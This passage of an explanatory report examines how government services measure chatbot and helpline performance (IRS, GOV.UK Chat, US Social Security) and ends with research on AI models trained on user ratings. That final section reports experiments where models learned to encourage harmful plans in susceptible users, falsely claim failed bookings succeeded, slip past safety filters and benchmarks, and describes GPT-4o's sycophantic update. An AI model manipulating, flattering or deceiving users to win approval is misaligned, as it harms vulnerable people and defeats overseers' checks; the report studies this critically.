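A further problem was the IRS's choice of which chats to count. When someone leaves the queue before reaching an employee, the IRS treats the chat as abandoned and omits it from its analysis of performance. Of the 635,684 codes, 290,181 recorded a resolved chat and 136,838 an abandoned one. Leaving out the abandoned chats gives a resolution rate of 58%, and including them gives 46%. The omission also affects the trend. Abandoned chats tripled from 33,781 in 2023 to 103,057 in 2024. With them, the number of unresolved chats rose by 90%, and without them by 44%. (The 2023 figures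 lack January, so both increases are somewhat too large.)

Neither rate measures how many people got what they needed. The IRS counts a chat as resolved if the employee referred the taxpayer to another part of the agency, and as unresolved if the connection dropped, even if the taxpayer already had an answer. TIGTA concluded that it could not determine the true number.

The IRS also had no performance measures for these chats, but it made live chat permanent in June 2025. Two years earlier, it had said in a public plan that new live chat features were saving time for taxpayers and employees, and officials had credited the chatbots with reducing phone calls. According to TIGTA, the IRS could not support either claim without analysing how the chats performed.

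The auditors found faults in the chatbot by using it themselves. In March 2025 they followed 206 routes through its menus and found 29 responses that needed improvement, including broken links and a form without instructions. They typed 53 terms into its search box, and 44 of them produced an inadequate response or none. The chatbot did not recognise "Debit Card", and some searches returned computer code. The Spanish version had no search box. Tests like these don't show how many users ran into each fault or how they felt about it, but they don't depend on people answering a survey, and the service can't influence the results by choosing whom to invite.

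### The duty to collect feedback

Federal rules already require agencies to ask users what they think. The rules are in Section 280 of Circular A-11, OMB's instructions to agencies on preparing and carrying out their budgets. The 2024 text of that section, OMB's *Managing Customer Experience and Improving Service Delivery*, applies its guidance on feedback surveys to all agencies and makes parts of it binding on "high-impact service providers", which OMB designates. The 2025 version makes the head of each agency responsible for that agency's service delivery.

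A high-impact provider must run at least one feedback survey for each designated service, according to the federal guide *Requirements for transforming federal customer experience and service delivery*. The survey should ask whether the interaction increased the person's trust in the provider, what made the difference or could have been better, and whether they want to add anything else. The IRS's collections chatbot and live chat are both designated services. TIGTA reads Section 280 as requiring agencies to make sure they receive the feedback and act on it, and found that the IRS did not comply.

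Section 280 requires the service provider to run the survey. A provider could follow the rule conscientiously and still have all the opportunities to raise the score that the disability helpline had. The rule can help an overseer establish that feedback exists, but the overseer would still need another way to check the result.

The IRS agreed with all nine of TIGTA's recommendations. It said it had already acted on four, including guidance for managers and formal reviews of how employees handle live chats, and planned to act on the other five. TIGTA had recommended that the IRS introduce a live chat survey and assess the results, but the IRS committed only to evaluating the options, assessing "the potential use" of a survey and then making recommendations. For the chatbot, it had asked its supplier to add a box for written comments. TIGTA's recommendations did not explicitly include saving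 the answers to the two existing questions, although a comment box would be of little use if the IRS didn't save the responses.

### The IRS's other answer about chatbot surveys

The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS that represents taxpayers, had meanwhile recommended measuring how well chatbots and voicebots serve people, including whether they resolve the problem. Its *2025 ARC Report Card* (2026) prints the IRS's reply that it had already implemented the recommendation because it "already collects data from surveys" about both. Users could say whether they were satisfied, whether the bot was easy to use and whether it had helped, and could add comments.

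This statement and what officials told TIGTA concern different chatbots, so they do not conflict. The survey described in the reply has more questions than the one on the collections chatbot, and it allows comments. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's 2025 report to Congress, the IRS also clarified to the Service in January 2026 that chatbots run by the Small Business/Self-Employed Division, which is responsible for collections, "do not use a survey". That is not quite accurate, since TIGTA found two questions on the screen. Perhaps the IRS did not count them as a survey because it did not keep the answers.

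*Automated Chatbot Interaction Survey*, an IRS request for OMB approval, supports this explanation. It covers eight chatbots on subjects such as refunds, identity theft and changes of address, but none on collections. The IRS's public list of current surveys also places the chatbot survey under a different division, Taxpayer Services.

Both statements can therefore be true. But the recommendation covered the IRS's chatbots in general, and the IRS did not mention in its reply that some had no working survey. A legislator who read only the reply would have thought the gap was closed. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service* lists the recommendation as partially adopted and closed, with the objection that satisfaction ratings alone don't show why an interaction failed. *Chatbot and Live Chat Technology* separately suggested that the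 IRS ask chatbot users for ratings and ideas for improvement. The IRS responded similarly, marking the suggestion as adopted because one of its other chatbots already asked whether the information was helpful.

The survey answers that the IRS did keep were unfavorable. From January to August 2025, 80% of responses to its chatbot survey, then a yes-or-no question about usefulness, were negative. Among users who answered the voicebot surveys, 49% of those tracking refunds and 60% of those tracking amended returns said the interaction had not helped. These figures show that a self-run survey doesn't always flatter the service. They still may not represent all users, because someone who quickly finds a refund date has little reason to stay and answer a question, while an angry user might welcome the chance.

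The survey in the OMB request has the same weakness. The IRS expected to send about 1.2 million invitations a year and get 30,848 responses, a response rate of 2.6%. It promised margins of error between 1 and 4.5 points for each chatbot, but those margins account only for random sampling error. It planned to exclude incomplete sessions, which would leave out many of the people who gave up, much as its phone survey misses callers who get cut off. The IRS also certified that it did not intend to publish the results or use them to substantially inform influential policy decisions. This seems likely to be the survey it offered the Taxpayer Advocate Service as a measure of performance. If so, the IRS had already told OMB that the results weren't meant for that kind of outside scrutiny.

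### GOV.UK Chat and its 45 survey responses

GOV.UK Chat does use generative AI. It answers questions about British government services, from tax to visas, using official guidance from the GOV.UK website. The Government Digital Service, which manages the website, built the assistant, and the latest version runs on Anthropic's Claude models. The team's March 2026 blog post, *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, describes two public pilots, the first on the web with 10,136 users and the second in the GOV.UK phone app with 641.

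The post's first finding is that people get answers faster with GOV.UK Chat. As support, it reports that 73% of app users in a follow-up survey found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied with it. The team analysed 45 responses from the app survey, a figure it gives further down in a list of research methods.

If all 45 people answered both questions, 33 found the assistant useful and 29 were satisfied. The post doesn't give these counts, but they are the only whole numbers out of 45 that round to 73% and 64%. The usual 95% margin of sampling error for usefulness is 1.96 × √(0.733 × 0.267 / 45), or about 13 percentage points. For satisfaction it is 14 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 78%.

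Even this range assumes that the 45 were a random sample of the 641 people in the pilot. More probably, they were the ones who felt like answering. The post doesn't include the number of people invited, but at most 7% of the pilot's users responded, assuming one response each. The other 596 users might have had quite different opinions.

It is possible to calculate how much difference they could make without assuming anything about them. Suppose that a fraction *r* of users responded and a fraction *s* of those were satisfied. The true share is lowest if every silent user was dissatisfied and highest if every silent user was satisfied:

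lowest possible share = *rs*

highest possible share = *rs* + (1 − *r*)

In the app pilot, the lowest possible share is 29 out of 641, or about 5%. Adding the 596 silent users gives the highest, 625 out of 641, or about 98%. Statisticians call these worst-case bounds. They account for nonresponse, but not for errors in the 45 answers, which politeness or confusing questions could cause.

The lower bound of 5% assumes that all 596 users who did not answer were dissatisfied, which is hardly credible. The bounds show how much the 64% figure depends on an assumption about those users. The gap between the bounds is always 1 − *r*, so only a higher response rate can narrow it. At its expected response rate, the IRS's chatbot survey would have bounds about 97 points apart, even though it would collect nearly 700 times as many responses as the British survey.

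An overseer can get a more useful range by supposing that satisfied users were somewhat more or less likely to respond than dissatisfied ones. The table applies the formula from the helpline example in reverse, starting from 29 satisfied users out of 45 and ignoring sampling error.

| Assumption about who responded | Satisfaction among all 641 users |
|---|---|
| Satisfied users three times as likely | 38% |
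| Satisfied users twice as likely | 48% |
| Both groups equally likely | 64% |
| Dissatisfied users twice as likely | 78% |
| Dissatisfied users three times as likely | 84% |
| No assumption | 5% to 98% |

The claim that most users were satisfied is false if satisfied users were more than about 1.8 times as likely to respond as other users. That difference isn't extreme. The ratio in the helpline example was about 2.7, and the same ratio here would mean that 40% of GOV.UK Chat users were satisfied. The post doesn't reveal the actual ratio.

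The 641 users may not have resembled the public either. They got the assistant through TestFlight, Apple's system for testing unfinished apps, so the pilot excluded Android users and people without smartphones.

The web pilot had a larger survey, with 576 responses. At that size, the margin of sampling error would be about 4 points, although at most 6% of the pilot's users responded. The post gives no satisfaction figure from this survey. Publishing the results of both the web and app surveys, each with its number of responses, would have given readers a better idea of how far to trust them. Preferring the app survey is still reasonable, since the team had changed the assistant between the pilots and would want opinions of the newer version.

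### What the pilots measured besides satisfaction

The survey was a small part of the research. In the web pilot, 99 people each attempted five timed tasks while researchers observed them remotely. This is a stronger test of the assistant than asking people whether it helped, because participants might overstate its usefulness out of politeness but would find it harder to finish a task without the right information. Another 15 people kept diaries for a week, which can record problems people forget by the time a survey arrives. The team also held 30 hours of video interviews and observations, and analysed the paths of 4,764 users through the service, including people who would never fill in a form.

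Answer quality received the most attention. Subject experts and automated tools judged whether answers met all the standards for official guidance, and in the app pilot the team reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions. Accuracy had risen from 76% in the earliest test to 90%. Many of the failed answers were incomplete rather than entirely wrong. The assistant now responds to 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% applies only to questions it answers, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer. That estimate doesn't depend on people's willingness to fill in a survey, but the organisation that built the assistant controlled the experts and scoring rules used to produce it.

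One study shows why an overseer needs this evidence alongside satisfaction scores. The team invited 144 people to try answers at four different speeds and found that satisfaction rose when answers seemed to arrive faster. But the latest and most capable AI models were slower than their predecessors. The Government Digital Service chose accuracy and accepted an average wait of 10.7 seconds. Because users often can't tell when guidance on tax or benefits is wrong, a team that had to meet a satisfaction target might have raised its score by choosing a quicker model that made more mistakes.

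The post's openness also deserves credit. It lists the number of people in almost every study, so anyone can work out how weak the 64% is. The IRS could offer nothing comparable for its collections chatbot because it had kept no answers.

### What followed the launch

The Government Digital Service made GOV.UK Chat available in the app on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and officially launched it on 14 May. Its launch announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), describes outside checks only on security. Experts, including the government's AI Security Institute, helped test the assistant's safety and its resistance to various risks. The pilots had already recorded 508 failed attempts to trick the assistant into giving inappropriate or harmful responses. Security tests don't measure whether people are satisfied with the service, and neither the March post nor the launch announcement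 mentions an independent survey of users or an outside evaluation of what they thought.

By the launch, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions. The announcement reports "the same level of performance" as in the recent pilot, without specifying which measures that covers or giving a new satisfaction figure. A reader asked in the comments what people without smartphones could use, and whether the team had statistics on digital exclusion. The team pointed to the website and to its plans for a web version, but gave no statistics.

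At the app pilot's response rate, a survey of those 7,800 users would get about 550 responses. The margin of sampling error would shrink from 14 points to 4, but the worst-case bounds would still be 93 points apart.

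## Social Security's telephone figures in the United States

The Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits in the United States, has far more data than the GOV.UK Chat team, with computer records of more than 90 million calls a year to its national 800 number. Its main published waiting time comes from those records, so it doesn't depend on who chooses to answer a survey. Yet that figure was 7 minutes in September 2025, at a time when callers who reached an employee had waited about 46 minutes on average.

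Since August 2024, a single cloud-based platform has answered Social Security's calls, managed the queue and run an AI bot that replies to 74 common questions. The same platform records the data and calculates the performance figures. According to *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's Office of the Inspector General, automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal year 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in fiscal year 2025, which ended on 30 September 2025. One goal in the agency's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* is to serve more phone customers through self-service.

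### How the audit came about

In June 2025 the office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, made test calls to Social Security's 800 number. *New War Room Investigation Reveals Trump Admin Dishonesty About Social Security Call Wait Times* (2025) reports that the average wait was 102 minutes and that most of the calls never reached a person. The agency's official average for that month was 13 minutes. In July Warren met the agency's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, and they agreed that the inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, should review the figures. Warren asked how long people were waiting, how the agency calculated its figures, and whether the public had received accurate and complete information.

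The auditors recalculated the monthly figures from the platform's call data for the whole fiscal year, tested the formulas, and compared the agency's records with the totals on its website. In December 2025 they reported that the published figures "were accurate" and that service had improved. The agency had served 68 million callers, 65% more than in the previous year. The auditors credited the new platform and a staffing change that, from July 2025, made about 1,000 field office employees available each day to answer the 800 number. The official average fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July.

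### Counting a callback as zero minutes

The official figure is the average speed of answer, which the agency defines as the average time that callers actively wait on hold before speaking to an employee. If the expected wait is longer than five minutes, the system offers to call the person back. Anyone who accepts the first offer is counted in the average as having waited zero minutes, however long the callback takes.

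Suppose ten people call. Three stay on hold for 60 minutes each, and seven accept a callback that comes after 110 minutes. The average speed of answer is (3 × 60 + 7 × 0) / 10, or 18 minutes. The average time to reach a person is (3 × 60 + 7 × 110) / 10, or 95 minutes.

These figures are approximate. In fiscal year 2025, Social Security employees answered 9.3 million calls from people who stayed on hold and reached 23.8 million people by callback. Those who were called back waited an average of 109 minutes. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* gives an average of 59 minutes for those who held. The average across both groups is about 95 minutes, compared with an official average of 15 minutes.

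The same calculation works for a single month. Let *h* be the share of callers who stay on hold, *q* their average wait and *c* the average wait for a callback:

average speed of answer = *hq*

average time to reach a person = *hq* + (1 − *h*)*c*

The audit gives *q*, *c* and the average speed of answer for each month, so anyone can work out *h* and then the time to reach a person. The result is approximate because some people hold for a while before accepting a callback.

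| Average, in minutes | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of answer (official figure) | 29.7 | 7.0 |
| Wait for callers who stayed on hold | 100 | 19 |
| Wait for a callback | 152 | 62 |
| Time to reach a person (estimate) | 137 | 46 |

Service got much better between January and September by all of these measures. The official figure is far below the time a caller will actually wait, but it did show the correct direction of change.

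The agency could improve its average speed of answer by persuading more people to accept callbacks, even if they then waited longer. If two of the three people on hold in the example switch to callbacks and nothing else changes, the average speed of answer falls from 18 minutes to 6, while the average time to reach a person rises from 95 minutes to 105. This incentive predates Bisignano. An older agency goal, *Improve the National 800 Number Service*, called for an average speed of answer under 12 minutes by September 2023 and listed introducing callbacks as part of achieving it.

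Callbacks still benefit callers. Agency officials told the Washington Post, in a story carried by the Star Tribune, that people who choose them spend less time on the phone. Waiting an hour for the phone to ring is easier than listening to hold music for that long. The average speed of answer is a reasonable measure of the time people spend on hold, but it doesn't measure how long they wait for help.

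Both the official average and the estimates in the table also leave out people who never got through. About 25 million calls in fiscal year 2025, more than a quarter of the total, ended without service. Some callers hung up or missed the callback, and others got a message to try again later because the queues were full. In March 2025, 29% of callers trying to reach an employee got that message. The system also cancels any callbacks still outstanding at the end of the day, so the average wait excludes the time those callers spent waiting.

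Leaving out callers who gave up probably makes the waits look shorter. In September 2025, those callers had waited 22 minutes on average, compared with 19 minutes for those who held until someone answered. The auditors could not report a median wait, which is less affected by a few very long calls, because the agency had no such data. The agency also had not recorded the estimated waits given to people who accepted callbacks, so nobody could check whether the calls came when expected.

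### Accuracy and relevance

To check whether a figure is accurate, an auditor takes its definition as given, applies it to the records and compares the result with what the agency published. To check whether the figure is relevant, someone has to find out what the public wants to know and whether the definition captures that. The average speed of answer passed the accuracy check, but a figure can pass that check under almost any definition. If the agency had averaged only the calls it answered within a minute, the auditors could have confirmed an average of less than a minute.

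The average speed of answer measures none of the things that a person calling about a missing payment presumably wants to know: how long it will take to reach someone, how likely they are to get through at all, and whether the call will solve the problem. It therefore lacks validity, as does the helpline's survey straight after the call.

The auditors gave readers much of what they needed to see this. They published the hold and callback waits and explained that the zeros lower the average. But they did not say whether the agency was publishing the right figure, and made no recommendations.

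Rein and Kornfield report in *Under Trump, government watchdogs losing their independence* (Washington Post, 2026) that an early draft also included a "total wait time", which averaged between 46 minutes and more than two hours in 2025. According to the document's revision history, someone deleted this figure after the agency had reviewed the draft. The agency and the inspector general's office did not answer the newspaper's questions, so it isn't clear who asked for the change or why. The deleted range matches the estimates in the table, which come entirely from numbers left in the final report. Readers of that report can therefore still estimate the total wait, but they have to calculate it themselves.

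The auditors checked accuracy by recalculating the figures from the platform's data, but they did not audit the platform itself. Recalculation can't detect records that were false from the start, as some police crime records in England and Wales were.

Until April 2025 the agency also miscounted automated calls. It counted the system's responses instead of calls, so someone who asked the bot about a replacement card and then about office locations counted as two calls. The auditors consider the figures accurate only from May onwards, but don't say whether the agency corrected the earlier months in its annual totals. Later figures suggest it may not have. A performance table the Social Security Administration sent to Senator Collins in 2026 shows 24.7 million callers served by automation from October 2024 to April 2025, or 3.5 million a month. Subtracting those callers from the audit's annual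 total leaves about 2 million a month for the rest of the year. Part of the drop must be due to call volume, which was unusually high in early 2025 after Congress changed the benefit rules.

The same table shows nearly a million automated calls a month in the first seven months of fiscal year 2024, not 300,000. The two sources may define automation differently, and the auditors did not check the 2024 data. Automation grew, but the increase could have been anywhere from twofold to almost tenfold.

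### The survey that automated callers didn't get

The agency also invited callers to take a survey after the call about how satisfied they were, whether the employee had been clear and respectful, and whether the agency had resolved their issue. In fiscal year 2025, 87% of those who answered the last question said the agency had resolved their issue at first contact. The audit does not include the satisfaction results or the number of people who responded.

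Callers who dealt only with automation could not take this survey. The system offered it only to people who had spoken to an employee. This is coverage error, and it grows as automation takes over more of the work. Let *a* be the share of served callers who dealt only with automation, *s* the share with a resolved issue among those who spoke to an employee, and *m* the share among those who dealt only with the machine:

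coverage error = *a*(*s* − *m*)

Suppose that *s* is 87% and *m* is 60%. The 60% is hypothetical, since nobody has measured *m*. If automation serves 10% of callers, the survey result is 2.7 percentage points too high. If it serves half of them, the result is 13.5 points too high, and the true figure is 73.5%. The published figure would be 87% in both cases. In fiscal year 2025, automation served 51% of the callers whom the agency counted as served. If the bot resolved a larger share of issues than employees did, the survey would understate the agency's success.

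Worst-case bounds show how much is unknown. If the 87% figure holds for everyone who spoke to an employee, those conversations resolved about 29 million of the year's 93.5 million calls. Automation handled another 35 million and may have resolved anywhere from none to all of them, so between 31% and 68% of all calls ended with the issue resolved. The share of people whose issue was resolved may be different, because someone who gave up on one call may have got through on a later one.

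Automation can also change the 87% figure. If the bot handles the simple questions, employees are left with the harder ones, and the share they resolve at first contact may fall even when they work as well as before. That drop in the survey result could look like a decline in service.

For feedback on automated calls, the agency relies on a form on its website. Anyone can use the form to comment on any way of contacting the agency, including calls with employees and with the bot. But callers have to find it themselves after hanging up, and some of them phoned because they don't use the internet. The form also has no sampling frame, so even thousands of complaints wouldn't show what share of callers were unhappy. The complaints about the bot that KFF Health News found on the agency's Facebook page have the same limitation.

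The agency told the auditors that it routinely reads transcripts of calls, including those with the bot, to find problems. Transcripts can reveal the bot's mistakes, but they may not show whether a caller who hung up after one answer was satisfied or had given up on getting a better one. The agency would probably count both callers as served, because it treats an automated call as abandoned only if the caller leaves before giving a response or completing a task. Between May and September 2025, 3.8 million callers left that early. By contrast, the IRS showed its chatbot users two questions, although it didn't keep the answers.

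### What the agency and Senator Warren made of the audit

Both sides claimed that the audit supported them. The agency's announcement, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), stresses that the auditors confirmed the published figures, that service improved, and that the agency served 65% more callers. All of this is in the audit, although the 65% depends partly on the doubtful count of automated calls. The announcement also states that the agency cut "the average wait time" from 30 minutes to 7. Those figures are average speeds of answer, and the audit doesn't support calling them waiting times.

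Warren told Nextgov that Bisignano had lied about the waits. According to Warren, the audit showed that they were more than three times as long as Bisignano had claimed and that tens of millions of callers could not get help. People who stayed on hold did wait more than three times as long, averaging 59 minutes against the official 15. Tens of millions of calls did end without help, though an unknown number of those callers got through on another attempt. The average wait on test calls by Warren's office was well above the 64.5 minutes that the auditors found for people on hold that month, but it was much closer to that figure than the official 13 minutes was.

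The audit does not address intent, so it does not show whether Bisignano lied. The agency had a consistent definition and applied it correctly. But Nextgov reports that Bisignano and the agency had used "wait time" and "average speed of answer" interchangeably, which is enough reason for people to feel misled.

### What the public could see

In March 2025 the agency's performance page showed the average hold wait, the average callback wait and the average speed of answer. In April the agency added live waiting times, updated every two minutes. In July it removed everything except the average speed of answer, the calls handled by automation, the total number of customers served and the percentage of calls answered within various times. By August the main figures were the average speed of answer and the number of calls handled by employees, with five charts comparing them to earlier years.

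The agency had five commissioners or acting commissioners during that fiscal year, and its experts told the auditors that the page reflected what the leadership at the time thought mattered most to the public. Bisignano told lawmakers that the agency had changed the figures so as not to discourage people from calling. A live display of a two-hour wait might put off someone who urgently needs help, but it could equally help people choose a quieter time to call. Concern about discouraging callers also doesn't explain why the agency stopped publishing monthly averages for past calls. Romig and O'Connor (2026) found that the hold and callback times were still missing in March 2026. Their paper, *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, came from a think tank critical of the staff cuts.

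### The figures in 2026

The official average wait fell overall during 2026, but the agency kept changing the baseline. In May the Social Security Administration (2026) announced a fall of 84%, from 42 minutes in the worst month of fiscal year 2024 to 6.6. A summer statement printed in the Cibola Citizen reports a 98% reduction, from 34 minutes to 0.6 in July 2026. The 34 minutes matches the average for the first seven months of fiscal year 2024, when waits were longer than in the year as a whole. *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), published in October, makes the fairest comparison. It compares two full years and shows a fall of almost 80%, from 28 minutes to 5.6. Even that fall may reflect both better service and a change in counting, because Romig and O'Connor date the callback option to 2024, so the earlier average may include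 fewer callbacks counted as zero-minute waits.

Other evidence also points to better service. The performance table shows that the 800 number answered 75% of calls between October 2025 and April 2026, up from 48% a year earlier, and that employees served 31% more callers. According to the October announcement, nobody had received a busy signal for six months.

Some of this came from moving staff. Nextgov's *Senate Democrats push Social Security on employee reassignments to phone line* (2026) says the agency moved benefits processors to the phones after only hours of training. Twelve Democrats asked why, and employees warned that claims would pile up. A better phone score could in principle hide such a backlog, but according to the agency's table, items waiting at its processing centres fell from 6.2 million to 4.9 million in the year to April 2026.

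Automation has also spread to the local field offices' own phone lines. It served 5.7 million of their callers from October to April, up from 1.4 million in the same months a year earlier. The audit did not cover those lines, which about four in ten callers use, according to Romig and O'Connor. If callers who deal only with automation there don't get a survey either, the group whose opinions are missing has grown again.

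At a House hearing in June 2026, Bisignano confirmed that callbacks still counted as zero minutes. According to 401(k) Specialist's *Social Security's Bisignano Reports 'Record Low' Wait Times, Yet Lawmakers Say Different*, a Democratic member cited the auditors' figure of nearly two hours for a callback, and Bisignano replied that callbacks generally took less than 30 minutes. Both figures could be right, because the auditors' data ended in September 2025 and waits had been falling.

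July's average speed of answer, 0.6 minutes, doesn't show how long most callers waited. Almost everyone could have gotten through at once, or 3% of callers could have held for 20 minutes while the other 97% waited hours for a callback. The high answer rate and the lack of busy signals make the first explanation much more likely, but the agency could remove the doubt by publishing the average callback time, which its platform was already tracking during the audit.

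## AI models trained on user ratings

AI developers use user ratings to train their models, so ratings can affect future conversations, while Social Security's average speed of answer only describes past calls. A helpline trained on its ratings would talk to callers in whatever way had earned it good ratings on earlier calls.

### How a rating changes the model

Developers train a language model on a large body of text and on examples of good answers, then refine it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the procedure for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI combines many signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

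Developers can train a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They can train a second model to predict what people will approve of and use its predictions as the reward, or they can adjust the chatbot directly towards responses that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down. Under either method, the reward depends on both what the response did for the user and how the user felt when the buttons appeared.

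Suppose a caller's benefit claim is stuck. One reply identifies a missing document, which the caller then has to find, and 60% of callers give it a thumbs-up. Another reassures callers that such delays are normal, and 70% give it a thumbs-up. The first reply gets people their money sooner, but training favours the second because callers rate the replies before any money arrives. A rise in approval produces the same reward whether the system is serving people better or making them easier to please.

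Researchers described this problem before chatbots were in wide use. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, imagined a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction. It might get the user hooked on addictive games, because a person with simple, predictable wants is easier to satisfy and gives higher ratings. Most reinforcement learning experiments at the time assumed that the true reward always reached the system intact. The researchers, who worked at DeepMind, replaced that assumption with a formula:

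observed feedback = *c*(state of the world, question asked, true feedback)

The function *c* represents corruption. Since the state of the world includes the user's mind, a system that changes the user's mind can change its own feedback. The researchers defined the true reward as the user's satisfaction according to their idealised preferences "prior to any manipulation". REALab is a simulated room in which a program collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the program's reward, and the program can push the blocks. The paper sets out the design and leaves extensive experiments for later.

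A system with an incentive to influence people may not act on it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) that limited data or insufficient training may keep a system from ever finding a way to influence people. Experiments were needed to learn whether language models would find one.

### Training a chatbot on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) experimented with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Simulated users talked to it and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only separate good and bad examples. Then they collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated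 the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

A second copy of Llama simulated the users in three of the settings, and GPT-4o-mini simulated them in the fourth, where Llama was not realistic enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the roughly 128,000 starting situations.

| Setting | What tended to earn good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use or violence | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
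| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the failure, which users could not see | Lie that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | The user doing it and enjoying it | Leave out the bad consequences |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The model's behaviour was almost entirely unproblematic at first. It developed these habits within a few rounds of training, although nobody had told it to manipulate or lie. The same happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

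At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore made only a minority "gameable", meaning that harmful tactics could win a good rating from them, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from the information it had about each user and to encourage their harmful plans, while still advising everyone else properly. In the main version, the gameable users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held when the descriptions did not imply this.

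### Why the average hides it

Suppose 2% of a helpline's callers are susceptible. Before training, 70% of ordinary callers and 40% of susceptible ones are satisfied, so the average is 0.98 × 70 + 0.02 × 40, or 69.4%. The system then learns to tell susceptible callers that a refusal was fair and that an appeal would only upset them. Satisfaction in this group jumps to 90%, and the average becomes 0.98 × 70 + 0.02 × 90, or 70.4%. In general, if *v* is the susceptible share:

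change in the average = *v* × (change among susceptible callers)

The average therefore cannot move by more than *v*, here two percentage points, however badly the system treats these people. For a one-point difference to exceed the usual 95% margin of error, the before and after surveys would each need about 16,000 replies. Even then, the overseer would see an improvement, although with a million callers a year, 20,000 people would be getting bad advice.

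Breaking the results down by age or region would help only if susceptible callers were concentrated in particular age groups or regions. In the experiment, the model identified them from personal details that a satisfaction survey would not record. Reading transcripts is more promising, but a random sample of 100 would contain only two of these calls on average, with a 13% chance of containing none.

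### Safeguards that partly failed

Williams and colleagues tested two main safeguards. The first, mixing standard safety examples into the training data, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when they made up 75% of the data.

The second approach was to have another AI model read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried several versions of this filter, including one with a written set of principles, one that scored harm from 1 to 5, and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users might never notice this kind of manipulation,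 though they would soon discover a missing ticket.

Published tests of sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model's scores matched the original's. Adding safety data improved harmful models' scores without fixing their behaviour in therapy conversations, so an auditor who relied on the scores would have preferred the wrong model. Having the model write out its reasoning before it answered was not a reliable check either, because its reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user.

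No real person took part in the study, which is its main weakness. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble and wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward it. They admit that the advice setting is unrealistic. The experiment therefore can't show how many real callers are susceptible, or what a system would learn from their messier ratings. Its models are also far smaller than those in commercial chatbots. It does establish that this kind of training can teach a model to find and exploit a small group of susceptible users, without anyone intending it. Testing this on real people would mean repeatedly exposing them to harmful advice, which is hard to justify.

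### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A commercial case followed within months, when OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The update included several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

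The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers.

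The warning signs before launch were weak. OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people on the old version. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. No test required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it later said that releasing the update because users liked it was "the wrong call".

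An A/B test solves some of the problems of a self-run survey. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, so the test can show whether a new version raises approval, but not why. Releasing an update later in some regions than in others has the same limitation if ratings are the only outcome measured.

User feedback helped cause the problem with the update and also helped OpenAI detect it. The company monitored usage, internal signals and user feedback for two days, and decided by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

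In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account a few days later, it promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some updates and clearer announcements of changes.

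Both accounts come from OpenAI, whose decision was at fault, and neither gives the size of the A/B test or the difference in ratings. OpenAI released several changes together, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings signal contributed. But the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate its mistake, and the episode shows that approval from real users can help a worse model pass a company's checks.

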